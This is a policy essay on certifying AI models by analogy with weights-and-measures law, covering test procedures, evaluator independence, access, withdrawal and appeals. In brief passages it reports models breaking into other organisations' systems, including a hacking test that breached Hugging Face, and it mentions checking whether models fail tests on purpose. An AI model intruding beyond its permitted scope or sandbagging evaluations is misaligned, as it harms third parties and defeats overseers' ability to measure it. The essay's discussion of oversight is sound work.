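The text of R 76 has lasted twenty years partly because a 5 kg weight tests a scale as well today as it did in 2006. Hacking tasks stop being useful much sooner, because developers train on them and they become too easy for newer models. A template procedure for AI testing would therefore need two parts. The first would rarely change, and would fix how testers draw tasks, how many they use, which formula and decision rule they apply, and which details of the set-up they record. The second would be a collection of tasks that a test body renews every few months. NIST's testing programme and the International Network's guidance already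 cover some of the first part, but neither includes a pass mark.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants public tests alongside the classified cyber benchmark. They would be published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI-testing unit that Taylor set up at NIST. One objection is that a public test shows people what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this decades ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. That is a good argument for publishing a test's method but a poor one for publishing its questions, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model on the answers. A public cipher avoids this problem because its key stays secret. A test body could publish its method immediately and each question after retiring it, so that outsiders could still look for mistakes.

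A scale's type certificate covers loads that nobody tested, but an AI certificate couldn't cover untested tasks, because a model that solves three versions of a question may fail the fourth. The certificate could list the tested model weights, prompt, tools, filters and computing limit, with the result and its uncertainty. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) suggests three questions for policymakers: what is claimed, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Its example of a mismatch is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that is often cited to support inflated claims about reasoning. A certificate would avoid this mismatch if it gave a score on 200 defined tasks and made no broader claim about "cyber capability".

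The certificate would also have to state what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI distinguishes between testing whether a model can plausibly produce an ability, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. Each needs a different set-up. In May 2026, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposed resolving the dispute over whose set-up to use by having an auditor run both the company's own and a standard one, and report both scores.

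The same proposal recommends that the tested version be extremely similar to the released one and describes checking this as a nontrivial problem. A hash solves most of the problem, because an inspector in the provider's data centre can compare the hash of the running files with the one on the certificate. Customers can't make this comparison, but a provider could show the certificate's number beside every answer, and showing a false number would be an offence. New Jersey similarly requires a version number on every breath test printout.

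### Changes approved in advance

AI developers could start logging every change now with little effort. Deciding which changes need a new test is harder. American medical device law offers a middle way between retesting after every change and never retesting.

In December 2022, Congress added Section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. The FDA recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use.

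Software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina is one example. Its plan might allow retraining whenever clinics buy a new kind of camera, provided the new version still finds at least 90% of cases in 2,000 photographs that doctors have already diagnosed. The manufacturer could not release a version that finds only 88%. To have the software detect glaucoma too, the manufacturer would need to submit a new application, because that is a new use.

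A change plan goes further than a traced update because it also requires evidence that the new software works. The EU's exemption for changes that a provider determined in advance follows a similar idea.

Change plans would suit narrow AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They fit general-purpose models less well, because these models have no single intended use and further training may change any of their abilities. A plan could still cover a new system prompt, a different filter or a lower computing limit. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for continuing evaluation with a basis in law instead of occasional technical tests, and change plans would give regulators a practical way to do this.

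Under a change plan, the manufacturer tests its own changes. For AI, the test body could keep the test questions to itself, run the new version automatically and report only whether it passed. It would also have to limit the number of attempts.

### Who should run the tests?

Companies write many of the tests they use to describe their own models. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to treating such tests as standards. NIST defines a written standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised organisation typically approves. In other fields, people agree on a standard before they evaluate products against it, but in AI the evaluation comes first and takes the standard's place.

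Abdu and Jacobs argue that this shifts authority to whoever writes the tests, because treating a test as a standard makes its writer look qualified to set standards. A company that publishes evaluations of child safety or election misinformation gains a reputation for expertise in those subjects, even if the people who know most about them had no part in the test. Because there are many benchmarks and little agreement on which are good, a company can also pick the ones that suit it.

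Abdu and Jacobs's objection applies to any borrowing from legal metrology. A numbered certificate from an official body could make a company's own hacking test look as authoritative as R 76. They do not think making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They want meaningful standards to exist before the evaluations, and procedures that give the public and experts on the relevant harms a say in both.

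Companies can dominate standard-setting too, as Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge. From around the 1980s, small groups of firms wrote technical standards faster by leaving out other interests. A second difficulty is delay. Abdu and Jacobs cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that for cars and aeroplanes. They read his comparison as an argument for delaying regulation and investing in research. Amodei was right that the science was immature, but that is also a reason to issue certificates with narrow limits.

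The two layers of a model procedure would answer much of the objection. After hearing from those affected, legislators would decide which harm matters, where to set the limit, and whether an uncertain result counts for or against the company. Technical staff would then write tasks to fit those decisions. A company could contribute tasks, just as a scale manufacturer can comment on a draft Recommendation, but it couldn't choose the limit.

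#### Access

Testers also need to see the product. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz pointed out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. In September several companies called for embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside a company. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the safety lab Apollo Research and the nonprofit evaluator METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

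Even full access would not by itself ensure useful results, a problem that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses. The Massachusetts Office of Alcohol Testing had unlimited access to its breath analysers, yet the courts threw out years of results because the office had not written down its procedures and had withheld records. An evaluator inside an AI company likewise needs a question and a pass mark fixed before the test, complete records, and the right to publish unwelcome results.

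But evaluators without access can't produce this evidence, however good their procedure is. They also need some privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluators' own information isn't adequately protected. The European Commission can provide some of this protection by requiring a provider to switch off its logging.

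#### Independence

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a frontier AI company may not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) replies that the forum's members are themselves closely tied to the industry through donors, charities and staff who move between the two. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows donors to an evaluator to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it does not stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluation.

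The last problem is the most serious, because an evaluator that depends on invitations can lose work even if no one tries to bribe it. A legal right of access for authorised bodies would largely remove this problem. Job offers are harder to regulate, because few people know how to test the most advanced models and a ban on everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of them. A waiting period is more realistic, and the Commission's rule on outside experts, which covers at least the previous 12 months, is a start.

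Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would require independent evaluators but no licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

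OIML has the same concern about private verifiers of fuel pumps. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve the problem, because a lenient auditor still earns more when the client hires it again.

The rival FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in a House committee, would license verifiers. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, applicants would have to show technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry, and could lose the licence for a material misrepresentation or a loss of independence. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that verifiers would also guard their reputations, because no developer wants to hire one known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer who wants to avoid delay and expense would prefer a quick, cheap check, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main thing keeping verifiers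 rigorous. Anthropic's draft lacks that threat because it would not license verifiers.

Anthropic answered the criticism in part. It called the bill's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough," promised to rewrite it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape control better than FRONTIER's.

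#### Money

Public testers have financial interests too. In D 1:2020, OIML warns that fees can make an institute reluctant to end a compulsory service that nobody needs any more. Unnecessary testing of scales might waste some money, but an AI institute that kept charging for a benchmark on which every leading model scored above 97% would also give the public false assurance. Each compulsory AI test should therefore have an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

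D 1 also recommends that fees reflect only the actual cost of the work, and suggests that authorities may want to approve private bodies' fees in advance. It leaves open whether a country should appoint one body or several competing ones. Competition can lower costs but may also lower quality.

Testers can refuse the industry's money altogether. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It must therefore rely on other funders, and Bak-Coleman points out that donors can have interests of their own. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends mixing money from companies, governments and donors so that no single funder is indispensable. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a testing body funded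 by the leading developers. Taylor criticises the plan for placing the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

Who pays for testing probably matters less than who chooses the tester. Developers could pay a fixed fee to the authority, which would then assign an authorised body to do the testing. Testers would then not lose customers for being strict.

### Recognition, surveillance, withdrawal and challenge

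In one respect, countries could share AI test results more easily than results for scales, because a scale may change in transit between laboratories and a copied file of model weights does not. An authority could send the same model to three test bodies, and if they reported 41%, 43% and 58%, the third must have used a different set-up or made a mistake. Such comparisons would build the trust countries need to recognise each other's results. As in the OIML system, a country would accept the foreign report but make its own decision, so two countries with different limits could use the same test. The International Network's guidance is a first step towards a common method, but it does not commit members to accept each other's results. Governments are also unlikely to share classified test tasks.

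Market surveillance may work better for hosted models than for scales, because an inspector can open an account in minutes and one test covers every customer who gets the same configuration. Testers would have to hide their identity from the provider, like inspectors who pose as shoppers, and write requests that look ordinary to the model. In Europe, Article 92 of the AI Act provides a legal basis by giving the Commission the power to evaluate models, but it does not require regular, unannounced checks.

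A provider can withdraw a hosted model from every customer at once, which no scale manufacturer can do. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed that a government can force such a withdrawal, though the department acted without a published threshold. D 1 recommends a graduated response, from education and warnings through fines to court orders. For AI, an authority could first order the provider to restore a certified filter, then suspend a single tool, and only then block the model.

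Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block any model. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of a blocking order to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. An inspector, by contrast, takes a dangerously inaccurate scale out of service before any dispute is settled. Stopping a model with millions of users is much more disruptive than removing a scale, so a short emergency order with quick court review would be a reasonable compromise.

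Developers should be able to challenge a test result, and so should people affected by decisions based on it. The breathalyzer cases showed that a challenge is of little use without records, including records of failed runs. Keeping the test questions secret need not prevent a challenge, because outside experts could examine them, as they did Draeger's source code in New Jersey. An AI tribunal could appoint reviewers who see the tasks and answers but may not share them. Outsiders cannot carry out such a review when the pass mark itself is classified, as it is in the American scheme.

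### One model release, from declaration to appeal

Suppose a country adopts these mechanisms. Its law requires stronger protection against theft of a model's weights unless a test shows, with 95% confidence, that the model can solve less than 50% of a defined class of hacking tasks. The law also prohibits any chatbot service whose safeguards let through more than 1% of a defined class of dangerous requests.

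A developer declares two configurations of a new model. The one for customers has a system prompt, a tool that runs code, a filter and a computing limit. The other has no filter and a higher computing limit, because a thief who stole the weights would not face the filter or the customer limit. Hashes identify all the files.

The authority assigns a test body, which draws 200 tasks in 40 groups of five related tasks. The unfiltered model solves 80 of them, or 40%. With the same allowance for related tasks as in the previous section, the upper bound on the solve rate is 48.5%, so the duty to strengthen security doesn't apply. The body also checks for signs that the model failed on purpose. It then sends 1,000 dangerous requests to the customer version, and 4 get through. The upper bound on that failure rate is about 0.9%, which is within the limit.

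The certificate lists both configurations, the edition of the task collection, and the results. It covers use with the code tool but not with web search. It expires after six months, or sooner if the developer makes a change outside its approved plan.

In the second month, the developer rewrites the system prompt to make answers shorter. The plan allows this if no more than 4 of 1,000 new requests get through, because with 5 the upper bound would exceed 1%. The test body runs the check, and 3 get through. The developer logs the new prompt's hash, and the certificate stays valid.

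Two months later, the developer trains the model further on programming and adds web search. Neither change is in the plan, so the body repeats the full test with new tasks. The filter passes again, but the unfiltered model now solves 104 of 200 tasks. Although the new version is still legal, the developer must strengthen its security before release. The version then gets a new certificate.

In the sixth month, inspectors with ordinary accounts send 500 dangerous requests in fresh wording, and 14 get through. If the true rate were 1%, 14 or more would get through in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The authority compares the running files with the certificate and finds that the developer has been using a smaller, cheaper filter at busy times without logging it. The authority orders the developer to restore the certified filter within a day or suspend the service.

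The developer restores the filter and appeals, arguing that some of the requests were harmless chemistry questions. A reviewer reads all 500, since removing harmless requests only from the 14 failures would favour the developer. The reviewer finds 40 harmless requests, including 6 of the 14 failures, which leaves 8 failures in 460. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 8 or more failures would be about 9%, so the authority can no longer conclude at the required level of confidence that the service broke the limit. The penalty for the unlogged filter remains because, as with the skipped thermometer in New Jersey, the authority doesn't have to prove that the missing step led to a wrong result.

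### Weights that anyone can download

The developer in this example controlled every copy of its model. Once a company publishes the weights, no authority can withdraw them, and the certificate stops applying to any copy that somebody alters.

Under R 76, a load cell can have its own certificate, but the complete scale still needs approval. A published model could likewise be certified as a component, and a company that built a product from it would need a certificate for the finished system. This would cover businesses that sell to the public, but not a criminal who downloads the model and removes its safeguards.

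The test before publication therefore matters more than it does for a hosted model. Testers would remove the safeguards, train the model on tasks similar to the dangerous ones and give it good tools. They would also have to allow for better methods discovered later. Suppose regulators expect such methods to raise scores by 10 percentage points within two years. To keep the model's score below 50% after two years, they would need an upper bound below 40% now. With 200 tasks in groups of five, the model could solve at most 63. This is a strict rule for a technology that many people use harmlessly, and the 10 points would be a guess, but regulators couldn't recall the published model if they guessed too low.

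### Models used only inside the company

Legal metrology concentrates on instruments whose readings affect other people, such as customers or drivers. An AI model can harm outsiders before it has customers. In the summer of 2026, a system running OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Taylor recounts, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing.

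Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Type approval is therefore the wrong model here, and audits of a factory's quality system come closer, as does Taylor's example of chip manufacturers, who measure a wafer after each production step instead of only at the end.

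The legal trigger would have to move from a model's release to its first use on company systems, or to its first test with internet access. Roll Call reports that the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act already covered risks from internal use and required licensed verifiers to check twice a year that developers were complying with its safety requirements. These checks could still miss a model that a company trains, uses and replaces between them. Embedded evaluators could see such a model, but they would need a duty to report to the authority, because a model that is never sold has no customers who might complain about it.

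### Tests that age faster than standards

OIML published consecutive editions of R 76 in 1992 and 2006. Leading models went from under 1% to above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months. At that rate, models could saturate 21 benchmarks in succession in the 14 years between the two editions.

Countries can choose how closely to tie their laws to a text. D 1's options include copying the text word for word, citing a particular edition, or treating compliance with it as sufficient but not necessary for meeting a general requirement. Citing an edition would fix one version of an AI test in law. The last option allows for newer tests, and the EU uses a similar arrangement for its Code of Practice.

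Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would leave more to the verifiers. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single method in law and for letting licensed bodies compete to improve theirs. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that the government can't simply run the necessary tests, because they don't exist yet. But two verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and developers would soon learn to hire the more lenient one. Having all verifiers use a common set of tasks, with freedom to add others, would limit this problem.

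An authority that replaces the tasks must also keep the limit as strict as the legislature made it. If the new tasks are harder, a model that solves 50% of them is more capable than one that solved 50% of the old ones. Stored models can help because their weights never change. Suppose an authority keeps four models that averaged 50% on the old collection, and they average 35% on the new one with the same set-up. The limit equivalent to 50% is then about 35%. This comparison doesn't measure how dangerous a model with either score is. It is like using a weight of unknown mass to check whether two scales agree, and it stops being useful if the new tasks test a different skill.
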